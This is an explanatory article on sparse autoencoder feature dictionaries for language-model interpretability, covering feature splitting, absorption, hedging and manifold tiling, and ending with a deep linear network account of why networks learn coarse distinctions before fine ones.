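# Growing hierarchical feature dictionaries from coarse to fine during training

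## What is a feature dictionary, and what would it mean to grow one from coarse to fine?

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers called an activation. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one activation per token at each layer. These numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

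A feature dictionary is a large set of directions in activation space, each of which should match one property of the input, such as a mention of a bird. A sum of a few of these directions should approximate any given activation.

Some of those properties are general and others specific. Researchers usually fix the size of the dictionary in advance and train all its entries together, as one flat list. The alternative is to start with a few general entries and add specific ones during training. Whether that is a good idea depends partly on whether general properties naturally come before specific ones, and one could look for that order in at least three processes.

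### Features as directions

Feature dictionaries are based on the working assumption that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If one of those directions represents "bird", the activation for "robin" has a large component along it, and the activation for "invoice" has almost none.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks can represent more features in a layer than the layer has numbers, when the features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it holds more features than that, some of their directions overlap, which causes some interference between them. This is called superposition.

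*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which has two features in one dimension. The first feature adds 1 to a number and the second subtracts 1. A positive value then indicates the first feature, a negative value the second, and zero neither. The scheme fails only when both features occur together and cancel. If each occurs independently on one input in a hundred, that happens on one input in ten thousand. The readout has to be nonlinear, because the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the two are. Three features can similarly share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. A single active feature can be recovered exactly, but all three at equal strength sum to zero and look like an empty input.

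### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 units, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, called latents.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation *x* and gives every latent *i* a strength:

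*f*ᵢ(*x*) = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is a learned list of weights, *c*ᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A latent is active, or fires, when its strength is above zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their strengths:

*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

The vector *d*ᵢ is the direction of latent *i*, with length one, and *b* is an offset that all inputs share. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions to make this loss small:

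‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*)

The left term is the reconstruction error, and the right term is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the strengths multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A constraint like this is essential because, with more latents than dimensions, a perfect reconstruction is easy to get and uninformative.

The L1 penalty shrinks the strengths of latents that should be active, which makes the reconstruction worse (*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* strongest latents on each input, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same cut across a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. TopK is now the most popular choice, according to Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Whichever constraint is used, sparsity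 is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024).

Many latents in a large dictionary are dead, meaning they never fire. A latent that has stopped firing contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives little or no training signal and tends to stay dead. Templeton and colleagues found that roughly 2% of latents were dead in an SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in one with 4 million and 65% in one with 34 million.

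One remedy, used by Bricken and colleagues, is to periodically reset the encoder weights of dead latents to match activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for about 10 million tokens, and adds an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to predict the live latents' reconstruction error. This requires about 10% more computation. Shi and colleagues report that with a recipe that included this loss, 7% of latents were dead in a dictionary of 16 million, compared with as many as 90% in large dictionaries without any remedy.

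A latent is a fitted unit, and a feature is a property that the network represents, but the two may not match. The researcher chooses the number of latents, so it is not an estimate of how many features there are. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to list the London boroughs, it could name all of them, but their largest SAE had latents for only about 60%.

### Parents and children

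A small tree of concepts will serve as the example throughout ("tree" at the bottom level is the plant):

- organism
  - animal
    - bird
    - fish
  - plant
    - tree
    - flower

A feature is the parent of another if the child occurs only when the parent does. For example, "animal" is a parent of "bird" because every bird is an animal, though "animal" often occurs alone. Three features of the tree are present on the word "robin": organism, animal and bird.

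The usual way to apply the definition to the latents of a trained SAE is to measure what *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) calls activation coverage. This is the fraction of inputs activating the candidate child that also activate the candidate parent. If the fraction exceeds a chosen threshold, the pair counts as parent and child.

Cao and colleagues show that unrelated latents can pass this test. One latent in their SAE fired mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning". A latent for political words like "Republican" passed as its child with perfect coverage because the time latent also fired weakly on those words. Another latent had no discernible meaning but counted as the parent of many others because it fired on 20% of all tokens. Coverage is therefore necessary but far from sufficient for a parent-child pair.

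When one feature implies another, as bird implies animal, sparsity favors combining them into a single latent. Suppose the directions for organism, animal and bird are perpendicular and have length one, and the activation for "robin" is their sum. Reconstructing it with a separate latent for each direction takes three active latents with a total strength of 3, while a single latent pointing along the sum can do it alone with a strength of √3, about 1.73. Both the L1 penalty and a TopK limit therefore favor the single latent. If there are enough latents, the sparsest dictionary has one each for bird, fish, tree and flower, and none for "animal".

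*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves a general version of this. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, no optimal solution of the ordinary L1 problem keeps the two as separate latents, unless their directions coincide. The proof concerns an idealized dictionary without the limits of a real encoder, but it still means that a missing "animal" latent is poor evidence that the network has no "animal" feature.

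### Three orders that are easy to confuse

Claims that coarse things come before fine ones can be about the studied network, the SAE's training, or a comparison between SAEs of different sizes.

Researchers can save copies of a language model as it trains and ask when its activations begin to separate animals from plants, and when they begin to separate birds from fish. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) takes this approach, fitting a continual series of SAEs over the course of a model's training.

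The SAE has its own training run, in which the network is already trained and frozen and the dictionary has a fixed size. How often a latent fires strongly affects how early it takes shape. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary gradient training learns a dictionary direction more slowly when its latent rarely fires. It also proves that a different update rule gives rare and common features the same local learning rate. This rule rescales each step by how much it changes the probability distribution that the model defines. The network activations are the same under either rule, so an order of this kind reflects how the SAE was trained and is little evidence about the network.

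The third comparison is between separate, fully trained SAEs of different sizes, to find the smallest in which a concept has its own latent. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in an SAE with 1 million latents, two in one with 4 million, and eleven in one with 34 million. Calling this "splitting" is slightly misleading, because no latent in one SAE ever turned into a latent in another. The researchers also checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the training data was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) derives the same pattern from a very simple model in which every feature either has a latent or lacks one, so the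 best use of *N* latents is to cover the *N* most frequent features.

A feature's frequency only partly indicates how general it is. Within one branch of the tree, the more general concept is at least as frequent, since every mention of a bird is also a mention of an animal. But a fine concept in one branch can be more frequent than a coarse concept in another. In a collection of fishing forums, "fish" would be far more common than "plant", so a dictionary that filled up in order of frequency would have a latent for "fish" before it had one for "plant". Evidence that a dictionary learns frequent features first is therefore not enough to show that it learns coarse features first.

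Evidence about one order also does not carry over to another. An SAE trained on a finished network receives activations in which every distinction is already present, and these activations do not show which distinctions the network learned first. A small SAE with latents only for "animal" and "plant" therefore does not show that the network once knew only those two. Templeton and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. Their SAEs trained on text much like Claude 3 Sonnet's training text, so they could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's data or in the model's data decided whether a latent appeared. A single dictionary is also limited evidence because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, two SAEs trained on the same data may learn different dictionaries.

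### Growing a dictionary, and why anyone would

Growing a dictionary means adding latents, or whole levels of a tree, after training has begun. In the example, an SAE might start with latents for animal and plant, train until they settle, and then gain four more for bird, fish, tree and flower. This requires choosing when to add latents, which directions to give them at first, and whether the old ones can still change. The closest common practice is Bricken and colleagues' method of resetting dead latents during training to target inputs that the SAE reconstructs poorly. But this keeps the total number of latents fixed, and the reset latents don't particularly tend to represent finer features than the old ones.

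Growing also differs from training every size at once. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train a single SAE whose first latents must reconstruct the input on their own, as must each larger set that includes them. The coarse and fine latents are trained together and are distinguished by their position in the list. In a grown dictionary, the coarse latents also start training before the fine ones. This order applies to the SAE's own training, so growing could be useful even if the network learned its distinctions in a different order, or fail even if the network learned coarse ones first.

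One reason to grow a dictionary is to save computation. Templeton and colleagues note that an SAE's computation scales with the number of latents times the number of training steps. An SAE that spent the first half of its steps at a quarter of its final size would use 62.5% as much computation as one at full size throughout. A tree can also save computation without growth. In the design of *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), a low-level latent can fire only if its high-level latent does, so the breed latents can be skipped when "dog" is off.

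Fine features tend to be rare, and the latents added last have the fewest training steps left to learn them. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues suppose in a rough estimate, the data it needs rises in proportion to the number of features. The late latents may then need extra training, which would offset much of the computation avoided by starting with a small dictionary.

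Another motive is to keep general features intact. Large flat dictionaries tend to lose them, for the reason the "robin" arithmetic illustrates, and the hope is that an "animal" latent that has already settled will survive when "bird" and "fish" are added. This would need some mechanism to preserve the latent, because merged latents still give a lower loss after growth, and an "animal" latent that remains free to change may erode anyway. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that parent features lost as SAEs get larger will return at still larger sizes. If so, growing the dictionary from coarse to fine would matter less for this purpose.

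The remaining reason to grow a dictionary is to give people a map of features they can browse, since nobody can read a list of millions of latents. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary can summarize a network's features, and that one might look at coarse features to learn the broad categories of behavior and at finer ones for the details. At present this requires matching latents across separately trained SAEs, and Bussmann and colleagues note that training a range of sizes takes a lot of compute. A grown dictionary would record which latent came from which, but this record might oversimplify how the features are related. When Bricken and colleagues traced latents for mathematics and physics text across three sizes, latents both split and merged from one size to the next, so the links did not form a tree.

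## What happens to the features when a dictionary is made larger or smaller?

In the simplest case, a small SAE would have latents for "animal" and "plant", and a larger one trained on the same activations would keep both and add "bird", "fish", "tree" and "flower". The hierarchy would then fill in from the top down as dictionaries got larger.

Real SAEs only partly behave like this. A general latent in a small SAE often has no counterpart in a larger one, or the counterpart fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. Small SAEs also give an impure set of general features, because their latents tend to contain pieces of features that the dictionary has no room for.

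### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a larger SAE replace one general latent in a smaller one. Their example was base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The smaller SAE had one latent that fired on base64 text, while the larger SAE had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for passages that encode ordinary text.

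Splitting like this can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, using the first letter of a token as a property whose correct value is known. One SAE with about 16,000 latents had one latent for lowercase L and another for uppercase L. Each is easy to describe, and together they serve the same purpose as a single "starts with L" latent.

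To count such splits, they trained a classifier for each letter that could use only *k* latents, and increased *k* by one each time. They counted a split whenever the extra latent raised the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03. The classifier for L improved sharply with a second latent, while the one for N barely changed. Sparser SAEs had more splits.

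Other cases are less tidy. One example comes from six SAEs with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents, all on the same four-layer language model, which was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The SAE with 300 latents has one for female words. It fires on girls' names, "she", "her" and "girl", and on rarer words like "aunt" and "queen". The SAE with 1,000 latents has one that looks almost the same, but it often doesn't fire on "Lily" and "Sue". Two other latents fire on those names instead, one on "Sue" and the other on "Lily" and similar names like "Luna".

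At 25,000 latents, the closest match to the old female-words latent fires only on forms of "she". The network probably still represents that Lily is a girl's name, and the direction of the "Lily" latent probably includes this information, but a reader can no longer identify it just by looking at which latents are active.

Tracing these latents from one size to the next means taking a latent in one SAE and finding latents in the next size up whose activation strengths closely match its own on the tokens where the larger SAE's latent is active. Repeating this for each match gives the next level. The result isn't a tree, because some latents have two or more parents. To draw it as a tree, one has to keep only each latent's strongest parent and hide the rest. Bricken and colleagues' latents for mathematics and physics didn't form a tree either.

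### Absorption

The gaps at "Lily" and "Sue" are examples of what Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption. The general latent remains and still looks general, but it fails to fire on cases where a more specific latent fires instead. This is worse than an ordinary split because a reader can't tell from the general latent that it has exceptions.

Absorption happens because training favors sparse codes, and absorption makes the code sparser. Suppose "animal" is present on 30% of inputs. Of these, 40% also have "bird", 40% have "fish", and 20% have neither. The three feature directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and the SAE has three latents. A code without absorption gives each feature its own latent. An absorbed code has one latent for animal and bird combined, another for animal and fish combined, and a third that fires only on animals that are neither.

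| Features present | Share of inputs | Active latents, honest code | Active latents, absorbed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Animal only | 6% | 1 | 1 |
| Animal and bird | 12% | 2 | 1 |
| Animal and fish | 12% | 2 | 1 |
| Average per input | | 0.54 | 0.30 |

Both codes reconstruct every input perfectly, so reconstruction error does not favor the one without absorption. The absorbed code uses 44% fewer active latents. Its advantage under the L1 penalty is smaller because a combined latent must fire at strength √2 to reproduce two features at once, but the average total strength still falls from 0.54 to 0.40.

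Training can also reach the absorbed code gradually. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a parent direction *p* and a child direction *c*, using a number δ that runs from 0 (honest) to 1 (fully absorbed). The parent latent has encoder weights *p* − δ*c* and direction *p*. The child latent has encoder weights *c* and direction *c* + δ*p*. When both features are present, the parent latent fires at strength 1 − δ and the child latent at strength 1, so the reconstruction is

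(1 − δ)*p* + (*c* + δ*p*) = *p* + *c*

This is exact for every δ. When only the parent is present, its latent fires at strength 1 and the child latent is off, which is also exact. The average total strength is

P(both) × (2 − δ) + P(parent only)

This falls steadily as δ rises, so gradient descent can move from the unabsorbed code to the absorbed one without passing through a worse solution. The proof allows the child's direction to be longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, as in the SAEs described earlier, the total on inputs with both features becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 to about 1.41.

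Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an SAE with four latents on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed one feature so that it occurred only alongside another, that pair showed absorption and the other two features were unaffected.

Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's intensity varied between inputs, its latent still fired alongside the child's, but at about 0.2 instead of 1. The combined latent adds a fixed amount of the parent for a given amount of the child, so the parent's own latent supplies the difference. Absorption can occur even without a perfect hierarchy. In another test, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both were present.

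In Gemma 2 2B, one latent detects tokens that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", where a latent for the word "short" fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction that a separate linear classifier finds. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.) That similarity is about a fifth of the main latent's, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the "starts with S" direction.

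The researchers then tested whether the model uses this component. Switching off the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction beforehand, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the latent has absorbed the general feature, and doesn't just point in a slightly similar direction by accident.

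"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with both dictionary size and sparsity. The measure probably undercounts, since it requires the general latents to be completely inactive and one specific latent to have a much larger effect than the rest. The parent features in these tests were the first letters of words, which are unusual in having little to do with meaning, so the rate for a concept like "animal" could be quite different.

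Dorrell treats absorption as a special case of splitting. After absorption, the "animal" latent means "an animal that is neither a bird nor a fish", so the dictionary has split animals into three categories that never overlap. Such categories can be stable in an optimal sparse dictionary, but a parent and child that fire together cannot.

This implies that in a well-trained SAE, no latent should fire only when another latent does. Dorrell looked for violations in about 14 million pairs of latents from an SAE on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and found none. Violations did appear when the same SAE ran on French or German Wikipedia or on code. For example, a latent for French loan words rarely fires on English text, but on French Wikipedia it fired so often that it was active whenever a latent for words like "as" was. So two latents can look like parent and child on one kind of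 text but not on another.

The same theory implies that splitting has no natural end. Whenever an input activates two latents, a third latent pointing in the input's direction could represent it more sparsely, as in the "robin" example. With unlimited latents, one optimal dictionary therefore has a latent for every data point. Inputs that lie in the same direction from the SAE's offset can share a latent, so the animal example needs only three and a fourth would add nothing, but real activations vary in far more ways. No real SAE comes close to this idealized limit, but it suggests that making a dictionary larger won't eventually reveal a bottom level of the tree.

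### How much of a larger dictionary is new?

Splitting and absorption rearrange information that the smaller SAE already had. A larger SAE also represents things that the smaller one missed altogether. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used a method called SAE stitching to separate these two effects.

Stitching copies a latent from the larger SAE into the smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. The error falls if the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, in which case it is called a novel latent. If the smaller SAE already has that information, the latent is called a reconstruction latent, and the error rises because the reconstruction now includes the information twice.

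Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity. For SAEs on GPT-2 small, a latent in the larger SAE counted as novel if its similarity to every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. For two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the cutoff was 0.4. They chose both cutoffs after looking at the data, and the share of latents counted as novel depends partly on that choice.

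When the GPT-2 dictionary doubled from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents (43%) were novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in the smaller SAE. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024), an earlier write-up by two of the same researchers, put the novel share at about 35%. Chance differences between training runs would produce a much smaller share, since 94% of latents had a match when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size.

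Based on these numbers, splitting seems to be a fairly small part of the change in this doubling. The other 879 latents in the larger SAE cover roughly what the 768 in the smaller one did. If nearly all of the smaller SAE's latents have a match, only about 110 of the 768 added latents describe old information in more detail, and the rest describe new information. The balance could be different at larger sizes.

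Swapping reconstruction latents into the smaller SAE in place of their counterparts mostly improves sparsity by lowering L0, while adding novel latents raises L0. Bussmann and Leask used this distinction to assemble dictionaries from the novel latents of a series of SAEs, starting with the smallest, and then retrained the directions. One with about 40,000 latents reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. But the assembled dictionaries had far more latents active at once. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, against 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size. An ordinary SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty would also reconstruct better, so it isn't clear that the assembled dictionaries are an improvement.

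Some reconstruction latents closely match several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues explain this with colored shapes. If there are three colors and three shapes, a small SAE can have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, and two of them fire on a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so only one fires. The sparsity penalty favors the nine latents, although they add no information. "Blue square" has two parents, "blue" and "square", and neither is a parent of the other.

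To see how common this is, the researchers trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a large SAE. The second SAE used about four latents to represent each direction. For example, it broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. The parts resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, which supports the idea that fine latents are often combinations of coarse ones.

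However, the breakdown explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The researchers also gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked it which of five latents they came from. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A latent like "Einstein" would need several parents in any hierarchy, which is a problem for methods that give each latent just one.

### Features that are curves

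Days of the week split more neatly. In a comment on their write-up, Bussmann and Leask describe a single latent for days of the week in the SAE with 768 latents. The SAE with 49,152 latents has latents for individual days and some that cover several days. The general latent's direction seems close to the average of the single-day directions.

Language models also place the days of the week in order around a loop, which takes up at least two dimensions. A feature that forms a curve or surface in activation space, instead of a single direction, is called a manifold. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* examines how such features could use up latents. Its simplest experiment used SAEs with 4, 8 or 24 latents, trained on points around a circle. Each latent covered an arc of the circle, and more latents meant shorter arcs and a slightly lower loss. Covering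 a curve with many local latents is called tiling.

Tiling uses latents that could otherwise represent new features. If one more latent always helps represent a common curve, it may be better to tile that curve more finely and leave rare features out.

The paper models this competition with two numbers. The *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with *n* latents is proportional to *n*^−β. A small β means that the loss on each feature keeps falling slowly as it gets more latents. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as

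*N*^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds only about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a curve, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

Whether real SAEs are in this situation is unresolved. The paper's strongest evidence against it comes from artificial features that varied in intensity as well as position, which is probably more realistic. On these, SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension. The paper also reports few latents with nearly identical directions in SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, though heavy tiling should produce many. Among the closest pairs inspected in one SAE, every pair had at least one dead latent.

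Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for tiling in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B using five types of SAE. They found latents that cover parts of a curve. Among the latents for calendar years, some carry information about the decade, while others respond to the final digit and so fire once every ten years. But these latents overlapped a lot, and reconstructing a curve took more of them than its number of dimensions would require. The researchers call this dilution. Their results show that SAEs spread curved features over many latents, but not that rare features are captured less well as a result.

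Tiling also makes it harder to define a fine feature. If the network represents years as a continuous curve, the boundaries between latents may depend on the SAE's size and training, even if a latent for the 1990s and one for 1994 look like parent and child. A latent for years ending in 4 doesn't belong under any one decade.

### Hedging

Large SAEs tend to damage general latents, but learning those latents with a small SAE causes a different problem. When a dictionary has too few latents, each one tends to take in some of the features that have no latent of their own. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this problem feature hedging.

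The animal example shows how it works. Keep the same data but allow only one latent, with no offset and no sparsity penalty. The latent we would want points along "animal", which is (1, 0, 0) if the three coordinates stand for animal, bird and fish. Since birds and fish are equally common, the best direction must be proportional to (1, *a*, *a*) for some *a*. Minimizing the reconstruction error is the same as maximizing the average squared projection of the inputs onto this direction. On inputs with an animal, that average is

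(0.8(1 + *a*)² + 0.2) / (1 + 2*a*²)

The maximum occurs where 2*a*² + 1.5*a* − 1 = 0, so *a* ≈ 0.43. The best direction is proportional to (1, 0.43, 0.43), with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to "animal" and 0.36 to each child. Its average squared error on animal inputs is 0.46, compared with 0.80 for the pure "animal" direction. The pure direction does worse because it reconstructs "animal" perfectly but misses "bird" and "fish" completely, and squared error weights a few large misses more heavily than many small ones.

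The training results match the calculation. On data with exactly these probabilities, in a space of 20 dimensions, an SAE with one latent learned the parent feature mixed with weaker versions of both children. The first latent of a Matryoshka SAE had the same flaw, because it has to reconstruct the input without the other latents.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso ran similar tests with two features and one latent. In the hierarchical case, the child appeared in 20% of the inputs that contained the parent. The latent's similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent, close to the 0.24 that the same calculation gives for these probabilities. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so including it doesn't make the latent fire more often.

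Hedging can happen without a hierarchy. When the two features were positively correlated but not hierarchical, a single latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but not a strong one. When they tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference. By the same logic, a latent for "bird" in a dictionary with no room for "fish" might point slightly away from "fish". When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them cleanly, but the SAE's offset picked up the other. With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly.

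Hedging and absorption are easy to confuse because both mix parent and child features. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. It adds part of the child to the parent latent's encoder weights and direction. Absorption comes from sparsity and gets worse as the dictionary grows. It subtracts the child from the parent latent's encoder weights, so the latent turns off when the child is present, but it leaves the latent's direction free of the child. Changing the dictionary's size therefore reduces one problem but worsens the other.

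A parent latent should lose its share of a child once the child gets its own latent, and the researchers used this to measure hedging in real models. They trained each SAE on 250 million tokens, then trained two copies for another 250 million, one unchanged and one with 64 extra latents. They measured how much the old latents' directions differed between the two copies along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the difference expected along random directions. Comparing only the directions rules out absorption, which changes the parent's encoder weights instead.

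In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much higher at 4,096 latents and below. It declined with size but never reached zero. BatchTopK SAEs had more hedging than SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty discourages mixing features that are only loosely correlated. The test covers only the 64 features that happened to get new latents, so it can show that hedging exists but can't find all of it.

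In one case the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent learned to fire on references to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use to link style sheets and other files. This is the change expected from hedging when one feature is a special case of another.

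Hedging also follows from Dorrell's theory. If an optimal dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", its "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. So a better training method wouldn't remove hedging unless it also changed the objective.

Whether the mixed latent is wrong is debatable. In the animal example, inputs with an animal form three clusters: animals alone, birds and fish. The average of these inputs is (1, 0.4, 0.4), almost exactly the direction the single latent learns. One could reasonably want a general latent that means "one of these three clusters" and points toward their average, with a more specific latent for each cluster. The weekday latent, which lies near the average of the days, could be described the same way. On this view, we know about the "pure" animal direction only because we built the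 data, and there is no agreed standard for what an SAE should learn here.

In this example, the mixed latent also works as a detector, since it fires on every input with an animal and on no others. But it adds some "fish" to the reconstruction of every bird. When latents for bird and fish are added later, each has to subtract the other's share unless the parent changes.

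## Why would a network learn coarse distinctions before fine ones?

Splitting, absorption and hedging happen in dictionaries for a network that has already finished training. There are mathematical reasons to expect that during its own training, the network learned to separate animals from plants before it learned to separate birds from fish.

A coarse distinction usually accounts for more of the data than a fine one. Telling animals from plants helps predict something about every organism, while telling birds from fish helps only with animals. In a network with more than one layer of weights, gradient descent learns patterns faster when they account for more of the data, so it tends to learn coarse distinctions first. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked this out exactly for a very simple kind of network.

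### Two layers of weights

The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as "can fly". It is a deep linear network, meaning it multiplies the input by one weight matrix and the result by another, with no nonlinear step like ReLU in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but it would learn very differently.

The network learns from the correlations between items and properties. Singular value decomposition splits these correlations into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties, and has a strength *s* (its singular value). In one mode, for instance, animals and the property "can move" have positive values, while plants and the property "has roots" have negative values.

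Let *a* be the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far. It starts near zero and ends at *s*. Each layer supplies one factor of it, so *a* = *w*₁*w*₂. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each factor in proportion to the other factor and to the remaining error:

d*w*₁/d*t* = (1/τ) *w*₂(*s* − *a*)

d*w*₂/d*t* = (1/τ) *w*₁(*s* − *a*)

Here τ sets the unit of time and is smaller when the learning rate is higher. If the two factors start out equal they stay equal, so each one squared is *a*, and the product rule gives

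d*a*/d*t* = (2/τ) *a*(*s* − *a*)

The curve is S-shaped. Learning is slow at first because *a* is tiny, then fast, then slow again as *a* approaches *s*. Starting from *a*₀, the mode is half learned at

*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1)

The logarithm changes little from one mode to another, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. A mode that is twice as strong takes about half as long to learn.

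With only one matrix there is no other factor to multiply by, so the equation becomes d*b*/d*t* = (*s* − *b*)/τ. If *b* starts from zero, every mode is half learned at about 0.7τ, whatever its strength, because a strong mode grows faster but has proportionally further to go. The order in which modes are learned therefore comes from having two layers that must grow together.

The derivation assumes that the weights start small and random, with the two layers balanced. It also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated with each other and that the learning rate is low enough for the network to see many examples before its weights change much. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which reviews this theory, notes that depth also biases linear networks toward low-rank solutions, which use few modes. This fits the equation, since a network that stops training early has learned only the strongest modes.

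### Four items in two branches

For example, the organism tree has four items (bird, fish, tree and flower) and one property for each of its seven nodes. A bird has the properties "organism", "animal" and "bird". It shares all 3 with itself, 2 with a fish, and 1 each with a tree and a flower, so its row in the table of overlaps is (3, 2, 1, 1).

The strength of each mode is the square root of an eigenvalue of this table. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which contrasts animals with plants, has 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The pattern (1, −1, 0, 0), which contrasts birds with fish, has 3 − 2 = 1, and so does the one for trees and flowers. (This uses sums over the four items in place of averages, which only changes the unit of time.) With *a*₀ = 0.001, the equation gives these times:

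| Mode | Strength | Half learned, two layers | Half learned, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all four items | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.5τ | 0.7τ |
| Animals versus plants | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.2τ | 0.7τ |
| Birds versus fish, trees versus flowers | 1 | 3.5τ | 0.7τ |

When the network has learned only the shared mode, it gives the same output for every item, the average of all four. Once it has also learned the animal–plant mode, it predicts "organism" and "animal" at full strength for a bird, and "bird" and "fish" at half strength each. Its output for a bird is then that of an average animal, which resembles the mixed latent that hedging produces in a small dictionary.

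So the network temporarily predicts that birds have some of the properties of fish. Saxe and colleagues call such errors illusory correlations. In their example, the network's prediction that a salmon can fly strengthens, then weakens as the network learns to separate fish from birds. They compare this to young children who say that worms have bones. Networks with one layer of weights provably never make this kind of error.

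The stages overlap a little. At 2.8τ, the animal–plant mode is at 90% of its final strength and the finer modes are at 21%. Smaller initial weights separate the stages more. With *a*₀ at a millionth, the gap between the times when the coarse and finer modes are half learned grows from 1.3τ to about 2.8τ, while each rise takes as long as before. A network that starts with large weights may show a much weaker coarse-to-fine order.

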